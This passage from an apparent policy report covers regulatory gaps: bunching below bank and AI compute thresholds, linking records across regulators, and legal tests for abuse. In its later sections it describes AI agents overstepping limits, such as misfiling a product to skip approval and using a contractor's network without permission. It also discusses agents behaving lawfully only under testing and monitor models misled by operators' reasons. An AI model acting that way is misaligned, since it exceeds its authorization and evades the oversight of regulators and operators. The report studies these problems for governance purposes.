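Alvero and colleagues found an excess of banks below both the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. They found no excess below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the result. They also found none below $10 billion or $50 billion before the Act.

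The size of the excess also shows what the duties cost. A bank just above the line gives up little by shrinking, while a much larger one would give up too much. Somewhere between them is a bank that is indifferent. In the study's model, if *d* is the natural logarithm of that bank's preferred size divided by the threshold, the cost of the duties as a share of profit is

*τ* = 1 − (1 + *d*) × *e*^(−*d*)

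The study estimates *τ* at 0.41% for the $10 billion line and a further 0.11% for the $50 billion line, or about $4.2 million a year in total for a bank with $50 billion. This is much less than banks' own estimates in surveys. By the formula, a cost of 0.41% is enough to keep below $10 billion any bank that would otherwise have grown to between $10 billion and about $11 billion. Such a small cost can have a visible effect because a bank loses almost no profit by being slightly smaller than its preferred size.

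A later change in the law provided another test of the method. Regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that bunching below $50 billion then declined, while banks began to bunch below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Banks also grew past $50 billion about twice as often as before. The bunching moved when the thresholds moved, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule. The paper has no result for the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it.

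### Applying the test to training compute

Compute thresholds look well suited to this test. Developers plan training runs in advance and can stop them early. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations also probably performs almost as well as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. If so, even modest duties could lead a developer to stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose an investigator has compute figures for all general-purpose models released in a year and fits a smooth curve to the bands further from the line. All the numbers here are invented:

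| Operations used in training | Models expected | Models observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ | 15 | 14 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ (just below the line) | 12 | 21 |
| 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ (just above the line) | 10 | 3 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 9 |

The band just below the line holds 21 models, nine more than expected. If models land in the bands independently of one another, the count should follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the average is known. With an average of 12, chance alone would produce 21 or more about 1.2% of the time. The shortage just above the line makes avoidance more plausible, because an excess without it might only mean that mid-sized models had become popular. Identifying which of the 21 models developers held back requires the records of individual developers.

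The 1.2% is also less reliable than it looks. The expected 12 is an estimate based on a few dozen models. If the right number were 15, chance would produce 21 or more about 8% of the time. Several of the 21 may come from one developer that trained a family of similar models, in which case they reflect something closer to one decision than to several. And if the investigator tried five bands before settling on this one, the chance of at least one such result is closer to 6%.

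The normal number of models in a size band is also harder to estimate than the normal number of banks. The banks in the study's sample grew by about 8% a year, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.6 times a year. A band that held the most advanced models one year may hold mid-sized ones the next, so earlier years are a poor guide unless the investigator adjusts for the growth. Epoch adjusts by expressing each model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) likewise estimates the whole distribution and then counts the models above each threshold. Both papers forecast how many models the rules will cover, but the same distributions could supply the expected counts for a bunching test.

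Poor compute estimates tend to hide bunching. Many developers publish no figures, so outsiders infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI found that its estimates made this way were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵. A real cluster of models just below the threshold would spread across neighbouring bands, and an investigator might miss it.

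Developers also have honest reasons to use less compute, and a design change that saves money can also avoid a legal duty. A better training method might cut a planned run from 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to 9 × 10²⁴, and the developer would take that saving even without a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes rapid gains in efficiency and a shift of compute from training to inference (running the finished model). *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each answer, and none of the compute thresholds the paper reviews counts that additional compute.

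Savings of this kind should shift models downwards by varying amounts, with no obvious reason for them to cluster just under 10²⁵. Investigators can therefore do what the bank studies did and repeat the test at values with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²⁵. They can also compare developers that sell in the EU with those that do not, since only the first group gains from staying below the EU threshold. If both groups bunch there, the cause is probably something other than the law.

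### Evidence from real models

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test for AI compute thresholds, and no other public evidence shows that a developer limited a model's compute to stay below a threshold. Researchers have described ways to do this, but only as proposals and warnings. *Beyond Training* lists four from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using more inference than would otherwise make sense. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, add that a developer may not need to change the model at all, because unclear rules on what to count leave room for gaming. For example, it might leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

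The public figures are too limited to show whether models bunch just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at or above the threshold, and another 22 that were probably below it but might not be. Six of the 33 had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, a range where bunching should leave few models. But developers had trained all of them before the EU's duties for such models began in August 2025. Epoch's choices also affect the count. It calculated 8.4 × 10²⁴ for one of the six, Inflection-2.5, but entered it at 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

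There are even fewer models to count above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first that Epoch identified was Grok-3, in February 2025. That year, Epoch forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

The most relevant disclosure came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. His statement is covered in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a forum post, backslashN notes that the figure includes the later stages of training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter points out in reply that "most" still allows the largest models to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

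The details suggest that Anthropic was not trying to avoid regulation when several of its models fell below the threshold. Some were far below 10²⁶, so they were not kept just short of it. McCandlish credited better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to bring in more of the company's own models. A company keeping its models under the threshold to escape the duties would have little reason to ask for that. Avoidance is still possible for a particular model, since Anthropic did not give a figure for each.

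The statement also shows how little outsiders knew. Days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations. Epoch had estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, and marked the figure as speculative. If estimates can be off by that much, an outsider could easily place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

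Bunching at the EU's threshold may also have only just begun. The European Commission could not investigate or fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Before then, a developer could ignore the duties at little risk and had less reason to restructure a training run to avoid them. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models planned after enforcement began will be a better test, although the Commission can reduce the benefit of staying below the threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it may designate a model as a systemic risk even if the provider never notified it.

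A threshold can also be a date. To test whether providers rush to use the AI Act's exemption for earlier launches, an investigator could count hiring-tool launches each week and look for an excess just before 2 December 2027 and a shortage just after. This test is easier than the one for compute because launch dates are public and exact.

### The data a regulator would need

| Method | What the regulator needs | Who has it |
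|---|---|---|
| Comparing supervisors | Every examination or complaint, including those closed without action, with its date, outcome, authority and the rule that assigned it | The supervisors |
| Difference-in-differences | The amount of activity inside and outside the regime, by place or type of use, for several years before and after the change | Companies on both sides of the perimeter |
| Bunching | Training compute for every model on both sides of the line, and how the developer counted it | Developers and the data centres they use |

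Agarwal and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve records, and outsiders did not even know the exact rotation schedule. An AI regulator that wants its consistency checked will have to keep such records and let researchers use them. Records of closed cases matter most, because leniency is often a decision not to act.

The hardest part of difference-in-differences is measuring activity that has left the regime. The mortgage study could measure this because a disclosure law makes most lenders report their loan applications, whether or not they are banks. AI has no reporting system as complete. A regulator could ask both regulated and exempt providers for a short annual return covering what each product does, how many people it affects, where they live, and which exemption, if any, the provider relies on. If the return covered only regulated products, a product relabeled to avoid regulation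 would disappear from the figures.

The same problem affects compute. The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold. The notifications therefore cover only models above the threshold, but a bunching test also needs data on models below it. The AI Office can now request information from providers of general-purpose models, so it could ask for compute figures for every model above, say, 10²⁴ operations.

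It would also need a way to check the answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that compute rules in the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on self-reported figures from developers. A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold can train a smaller model or under-report its compute, and both produce the same cluster below the threshold in the data. Records from data centres could distinguish the two. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip type, hours used and purpose of all its computing work.

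The regulator still has to convert chip-hours into operations. Suppose a developer used 6.94 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 35% of that speed on average, the total is about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. At 45%, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The regulator should therefore ask for the measured speed of each run, because a developer near the threshold could otherwise assume a speed that puts its total below it.

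## Linking records across regulators

Aggregate data can show that companies as a group have moved away from a rule, but not that one operator has spread its activity over several regulators so that each sees only a harmless part. To find that operator, investigators have to join records that different authorities hold. Financial regulators and tax offices have tried this for decades, with some success and at considerable cost.

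### Payments split to stay under a limit

American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 for one customer in a day. Someone with $45,000 in cash may try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 at each of five banks, which investigators call structuring. Structuring produces an unusual number of deposits just below the limit. US law makes it a crime to split payments in order to avoid the report, even if the person earned the money honestly.

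A bank adds up each customer's cash transactions across its branches. Its software also looks for repeated payments just under the reporting limit and for accounts that share an address or phone number. If the pattern looks deliberate, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, and must not tell the customer. FinCEN holds the reports from all banks, so its analysts can search them all for a single name.

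The person with five banks may still escape detection, because each bank receives only one ordinary-looking deposit of $9,000 and FinCEN therefore has no reports to link. A central database of reports can't reveal a scheme if every part of it stays below the reporting limit.

Innocent people also match the pattern. A shop whose insurance covers up to $10,000 in cash has a good reason to deposit $9,000 at a time. In 2017, the inspector general for the IRS found that the money had a legal source in about 91% of the structuring investigations he sampled. Two years later, Congress limited the agency's seizures in structuring cases to money that came from crime or was structured to hide another crime.

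### One code for each company

When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, other banks struggled to add up what it owed them, partly because their databases recorded its many companies under different names. The G20 governments then backed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. More than 2.5 million entities have one. Each code's public record lists the entity's name and address and should also list its direct and ultimate parent companies.

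This would expose the hiring company that split into two subsidiaries to avoid an audit, because a regulator could add up the applicants both subsidiaries report under the same ultimate parent.

The method fails if one person owns both companies directly, because the LEI system defines a company's parent as the entity whose accounts include that company's, and a person doesn't publish such accounts. Entities can also decline to name a parent for certain reasons, and many let their codes lapse instead of renewing them each year.

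A code usually costs a company less than $100 a year. The consultancy McKinsey and the foundation that runs the system estimated in 2017 that wider use would save investment banks more than $150 million a year by reducing paperwork. That estimate doesn't measure how much abuse the codes expose.

### A shared record of trades

Investigators can use an identifier to find out who acted, but they also need the orders to see what a trader did across several markets. On 6 May 2010, US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took months to work out what had happened.

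Two sets of records can be linked only through key fields that appear in both, such as a customer number. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), some of the agency's older data sources had no key fields in common, and others recorded them too coarsely. In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT, completed in 2024, tracks every order for listed shares and share options from placement to execution or cancellation.

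A December 2024 case shows what this makes possible. The SEC charged a Florida man with spoofing, placing orders to move a price and cancelling them before anyone can fill them. According to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, he made over $380,000 and sometimes used accounts at different brokers or in other people's names. Each broker could see only its own part of the trading. The SEC's older system for requesting records from brokers would not have helped much either, because it covers completed trades but not cancelled orders.

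Better Markets also cites a $47 million scheme to trade ahead of a large investor, and argues that the SEC could not have uncovered such cases without the CAT. The SEC's press releases state that staff used the database, but not that they would have missed the cases without it.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown far more than expected, and cuts reduced the 2026 budget to $156 million. Better Markets compares the cost with losses of more than $750 million in the securities and investment frauds that led to criminal sentences in 2025. But that total includes frauds that no trading record would reveal, so it isn't an estimate of what the CAT saves.

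The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025 but left the system intact. The SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. A trade association and Citadel Securities challenged the SEC again, and on 14 July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the SEC's decision while the case is pending.

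On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running the Consolidated Audit Trail itself. Brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same data directly to the agency, and Congress would pay for the system, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for public comment. The proposal would end the argument between exchanges and brokers, but the record would then depend on Congress approving the money.

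### Making designers report their schemes

Identifiers and trading records help only if investigators recognise the pattern. Some tax authorities instead require the people who design an avoidance scheme to explain it. Under the UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes rules (DOTAS), in force since 2004, a promoter who offers a scheme with certain hallmarks, such as an unusually high fee or a demand for secrecy, has a few days to tell the tax authority, HMRC, how it works. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which every client must put on their tax return. HMRC can then find all the returns that use the scheme, even though each looks ordinary by itself.

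The UK's National Audit Office reviewed the results in 2012. Promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 schemes, and HMRC estimated that the resulting law changes had closed off over £12 billion of avoidance. But promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and HMRC had about 41,000 open cases. With disclosure, the government closed loopholes much faster than HMRC dealt with the people who had already used them. The number of disclosures has since fallen sharply, which could mean that promoters design fewer schemes or that they report a smaller share of them.

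The EU's version, a 2018 directive known as DAC6, covers cross-border arrangements. Advisers have 30 days to report any that has a listed hallmark, and national tax authorities share the reports through a central directory. Some hallmarks trigger the duty only if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits, while others trigger it whatever the purpose. A report is therefore not evidence of avoidance, and cautious advisers may report ordinary business deals.

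### Identifiers for AI agents

Banks can at least rely on a customer having a name and an address. *How to Count AIs* describes a household agent that creates 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and consults agents from other companies. Months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use that connection or for whom it was acting.

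*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two problems, thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AIs into distinct agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself.

Linking records depends mostly on thin identity. If every filing that an agent makes carries its operator's LEI, a regulator can group the operator's filings no matter how many agents wrote them. A code that identified only the agent would be easy to defeat, because a new copy of an agent costs almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide behind large numbers of agents as they now hide behind chains of subsidiaries.

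When one agent serves several owners, regulators need a code that identifies that particular agent, including its instructions and memory. Suppose 20 unrelated companies hire the same compliance agent, and it steers all of them through the same gap. Grouping filings by owner would show only one odd filing per company. Grouping them by underlying model could mix in filings from thousands of other businesses that use the model for unrelated work.

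Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. They argue that AIs in charge of an A-corp's money and computing power would share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, so each A-corp would come to behave like a single agent. Nobody has tested this prediction. Owners can also evade the disclosure rule in a familiar way, by paying somebody else to register in their place. Arbel and colleagues also think that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so governments would have to require A-corps, for example as a condition of access to the US market.

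Identifiers will not reveal a pattern among agents that share no owner or designer. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites research in which trading algorithms learned to keep profits artificially high without any agreement or communication. To find such behaviour, regulators have to compare what agents do as well as who owns them.

### Shared incidents and disclosed routes

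Suppose an AI agent recommends loans, and three regulators each investigate only once they have received ten complaints. The data protection authority has four complaints that the agent read users' bank statements without permission. The financial regulator has four about unaffordable loans, and the consumer authority has four about fees. None of them investigates, although together they have twelve complaints about the same agent.

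A shared incident record would need the same key fields from every authority: the operator's LEI, the agent's code, the model version, the date and the type of harm. It would also need a number for each incident. If the same four users complained to all three authorities, a system without incident numbers would count twelve incidents instead of four. Incident laws leave many events unreported, so the record should include complaints as well as companies' own reports.

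Law firms, consultancies and anyone else who designs ways around AI rules for others could have a duty to disclose them. The hallmarks that trigger disclosure might be a fee that depends on the compliance cost saved, or a step whose only effect is to change which regulator is responsible. As under DOTAS, each disclosed workaround would get a number that its users must put on every filing. Regulators could then match records by that number, even if their records have no other field in common.

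If an operator's own agent designs the route, the duty to disclose would have to fall on the operator, as DOTAS already requires for schemes a company devises in-house. But the operator may not know there is anything to disclose, and asking the agent may not help, since the model in SocioHack failed to identify most of its own loopholes.

### Can language models read the linked records?

Someone still has to recognise abuse in the joined records, and there may be far too many for people to read. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise abuse in simulated trading. In each of 900 test cases, a model was given one marked transaction with up to four others on either side, and had to decide whether the marked one was part of a manipulation such as spoofing. It was in half of the cases.

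The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor with 60% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 72%. F1 is high only if both are high, so a monitor can't get a good score by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

In one version, the account names hinted at each trader's role. In the other, the researchers replaced them with neutral names and left the transactions unchanged. Precision and recall in the table are for the neutral names, and the F1 scores are averages over 45 groups of cases.

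| Monitor | F1, revealing names | F1, neutral names | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixed rules | – | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| Supervised detector | – | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Replacing the names with neutral ones lowered the models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, so part of their apparent skill came from recognizing the names. A real manipulator would choose a harmless-sounding name, so anyone testing a monitor on AI filings should also replace company and product names first.

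The supervised detector is a simple statistical model that uses 17 numbers calculated from the same transactions. It beat every language model by at least 18 points. But it had learned from 900 labelled examples made by the same generator, while the language models had none. A regulator looking for a new kind of abuse won't have 900 confirmed cases to train on. The fixed rules needed no training examples and still did about as well as the best language models, so they are a sensible place to start.

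A second experiment suggests that operators' explanations can mislead a model that checks their actions. Models judged whether trading orders obeyed the rules. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it was given only the order and the circumstances, and 19 when it was also given the trader's reasons. Explicitly telling it to check the order reduced this to 2. The effect was not clear for the other three models.

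All of this took place in one simulated market that displayed at most nine transactions at a time. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a model can connect records from different regulators, which may be months apart and in different formats.

### Why most flags will be wrong

Real data contain far less abuse than the 50% in that test. Suppose a program links one million pairs of records from different regulators, and 0.1% of the pairs, or 1,000, reflect real abuse. A detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

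| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. The detector is good, but there are 999 innocent pairs for every abusive one, so even its low false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The 1% false alarm rate is also optimistic. The supervised detector in ReguSim raised false alarms on roughly 10% of innocent cases, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

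A flag is therefore only a reason to look further. Investigators can prioritize flags using evidence the detector did not use, such as a shared bank account. Suppose 60% of the abusive flagged pairs share an account and only 3% of the innocent ones do. That leaves 540 abusive pairs and about 300 innocent ones, so about 64% of the pairs that share an account are abusive. Among these, the cases that could harm the most people should come first.

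The other 10,050 flags still contain 360 abusive pairs. If the investigator checked a random 500 of these flags, they would find about 18 abusive pairs and could estimate that the whole group contains between 200 and 530. The sample would also show whether the ranking misses a particular type of abuse.

Random sampling doesn't work for pairs the detector never flagged, because only about 1 in 10,000 is abusive and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The investigator can instead plant invented cases in a copy of the data and count how many the detector misses, though this covers only the kinds of abuse that someone thought to invent.

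### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A database that can link everyone's activity is also dangerous if it leaks. The head of the trade association that challenged the CAT called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and SEC commissioner Peirce described it as "perilous to privacy" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and most names, addresses and birth years in 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges delete those they already held.

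The CAT still gives each customer a code that lets investigators connect one person's accounts at different brokers, but they have to get the person's name from another system. Better Markets objects that this slows investigations and protects little, because brokers hold the same details. It also criticises the deletion of data older than three years, when the SEC generally has five years to bring a fraud case.

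Secrecy laws restrict sharing between regulators even when everyone agrees it would be useful. Regulators can often use a company's information only for the purpose for which they collected it, and tax records have especially strong protection. Lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality. In December 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the part of DAC6 that required lawyers who could not report a tax scheme to tell the other advisers to report it. A duty to disclose arrangements that exploit gaps in AI oversight would meet the same objection, since lawyers would design many of them.

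Regulators could reduce these problems by matching codes before they share any files. Each would use a shared secret key to turn an operator's LEI into a code, and send a separate matching office only the code, the month and the type of activity. The office could see that the same code came from three regulators without learning which company it stands for. Those three would then check whether the law lets them share their files with one another. The office must not have the key, because LEIs are public and it could use the key to compute the code of every company that has one.

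Investigators' time may cost more than the database. If each flag takes 20 hours to check, the 840 best flags from the example would occupy about ten people for a year. Checking all 10,890 would occupy about 128 people, slightly more than the staff of the EU's AI Office in late 2025.

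## Deciding whether a case is abuse and closing the gap

An investigator who finds a flag in linked records or an odd jump in aggregate data has to decide whether the operator abused a gap and, separately, whether the rule should change. For example, the images that people made privately with Grok fell into a real gap, but there was no sign that xAI had planned it.

### Four questions

The examiner first asks whether the substance changed or only the form, by comparing which decisions the system made before and after the change, about whom and with what risks. Turning clients away is a change of substance, but splitting a hiring tool between two subsidiaries is not. Technical changes are harder to judge. Yew and colleagues describe seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals instead, which produced crops with similar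 qualities. The examiner should therefore give more weight to the risk that lawmakers wanted to control than to how the product works inside.

Almost every operator can name a reason for restructuring other than lighter rules, so it helps more to calculate whether that reason would have been enough than to ask for an explanation. Suppose a restructuring costs €130,000, saves €400,000 in compliance costs and brings €20,000 in ordinary business benefits. Without the compliance saving, the company would lose €110,000, so the lighter rules were decisive. If the ordinary benefits were €200,000, the company would have restructured anyway.

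The examiner also checks whether the change left a harm ungoverned, using the coverage matrix as it stood on the date of the conduct. A lender that moves to another licensing authority that imposes similar duties has chosen its supervisor, but its customers keep their protection. They lose that protection if the move leaves the lender with no supervisor.

The last question is whether a manager, an adviser or an AI agent chose the route. The answer makes no difference to the customers, but it may decide whether the operator deserves punishment, and it shows where to intervene to prevent a repeat.

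### How courts look behind the form

In 1987 the German company Emsland-Stärke exported starch products to Switzerland and collected an EU export refund, a payment that made up for lower prices on world markets. Soon after clearing Swiss customs, the goods went back to Germany unaltered. The two Swiss buyers shared an address and managers. The exporter had formally met the conditions for the refund.

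The EU's Court of Justice set out a two-part test for abuse in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000). Under the objective part, the conduct must meet the formal conditions of a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Under the subjective part, the company must have intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially. The Court left it to the German courts to apply the test, and said that collusion between the exporter and the Swiss importer could prove the intention.

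The Court has since applied similar reasoning to value added tax and company taxation, and it treats the ban on abuse as a general principle of EU law. An authority could therefore invoke the ban against a company that exploits an exemption in the AI Act, although no court appears to have applied it this way yet. Cancelling the exemption would probably be easier than fining the company for using it. In the starch case, the Court reasoned that repaying the refund was not a penalty and so did not need the clear legal basis that a penalty does.

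Many tax laws contain a written version of this test, called a general anti-avoidance rule. The UK's rule, which dates from 2013, applies if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement, and if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before it uses the rule. Because the conclusion about purpose only has to be reasonable, the authority can infer the purpose from the arrangement without a confession.

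Cancelling the advantage is a weak deterrent by itself. In the earlier example, a company spent €10,000 on legal reasoning to save €400,000 in compliance costs. If the company risks only losing that saving, using the gap is profitable unless the chance of losing it exceeds 97.5%. The UK has added a penalty of 60% of the tax since 2016. A penalty of 60% of the saving would lower the company's break-even point to about 61%.

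### When an agent chose the route

The subjective part of the test is hard to apply when nobody at the company intended to exploit a gap. In an earlier example, managers asked only for a launch by Friday, and their agent filed a loan adviser as "financial education" to skip a six-week approval.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should not search for a real intention behind what an AI program does, and should instead presume that it meant to bring about any result that was reasonably foreseeable. They would hold the people who use these programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. A company should not owe a lighter duty just because it gave a job to an AI agent instead of an employee. Some laws require a guilty mind so that fear of liability does not stop people from speaking or acting freely, but Ayres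 and Balkin argue that today's software has no such freedom to protect.

Their presumption is too broad to identify abuse by itself, because lighter duties are a foreseeable consequence of every exemption, including those lawmakers want companies to use. The objective part of the test therefore has to separate ordinary use from abuse.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, offer five factors for treating an agent's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it took, whether it pursued its goal past obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Responsibility stays with the people who develop, deploy, integrate and use the agent. In 50 trials where one step after another failed, their agents never drifted from the assigned goal.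 Persistence is therefore a poor sign of abuse, because an agent doing legitimate work will persist too.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would let a court weigh many kinds of evidence together, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and its conduct. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so written reasoning that shows no wrongdoing is weak evidence of innocence.

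An examiner can repeat an AI agent's decision with the gap closed, as in the paired test, which no court can do with a manager's decision. This method fits the approach to AI that most participants favoured at a workshop in Cambridge, which was to infer the mental state that best explains the behaviour, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Many of them still doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. To repeat the decision, the examiner needs the original model version, instructions and files, so an authority should order the company to preserve them at once.

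Some rules already don't require human intent. According to Lawfare, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's ban on manipulation cover systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it.

### Agents built to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent unlawful conduct than judge it afterwards. Their law-following AI agents would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring such agents is strongest where AI exercises government power, because immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. They are unsure when private companies should face the same requirement.

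Gaps are a hard case for this proposal because the letter of the law permits exploiting them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, sees a dilemma. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what each rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

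Designers also have to decide whose law the agent follows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several options, including the law where the servers are, where the developer or user is, and where the people affected are. If the servers' location determined the law, a company could change its agent's legal duties by renting a data centre elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues want tests of how accurately agents determine which law applies.

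An agent could avoid part of Hernandez Delgado's dilemma by predicting what a court would decide, an option that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. In the EU, its prediction would have to account for the *Emsland-Stärke* test, so it would follow a rule's purpose about as far as judges do. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the agent must not count on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. It should not count on escaping notice either, though Gemini 3 Flash apparently did so in the tests by Okamoto and colleagues.

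Prediction is also limited, because some legal questions never reach a court and the models in the Shelter Check tests accepted weak arguments too readily.

Hernandez Delgado also fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully under testing and differently once oversight weakens. Speakers at the Cambridge workshop raised the opposite concern, that agents might comply too well and give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to apply so strictly.

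A more modest design might prevent much of the trouble with gaps by requiring an agent to tell a named person whenever a filing relies on an exemption, and to wait for approval. Authorities could also borrow nullification from O'Keefe and colleagues, who suggest that a person should be able to cancel a bad contract that a lawless agent talked them into. Similarly, a registration that an agent obtained through a gap could be void if it defeated the rule's purpose. The company would lose the advantage, and nobody would have to prove what the agent intended.

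### Five ways to close a gap

No single remedy works for every gap. The table applies five of them to cases from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Hiring company that splits in two | Images made in a private chatbot | AIG's swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based catch-all rule | Yes, once an authority brings a case | No, since nobody rearranged anything | Unlikely, since Congress exempted swaps deliberately |
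| Same rule for the same activity | No, both halves stay below the threshold | Yes | Yes, if the rule treats swaps as insurance |
| One supervisor for the group | Yes, if it may add the halves together | No, it would have no rule to enforce | AIG had one, and it failed |
| Shared jurisdiction | No | Only if the second authority has a rule that applies | Only if the second authority has power over swaps |
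| Single national rule | No | No, the UK's law was already national | No, the exemption was national |

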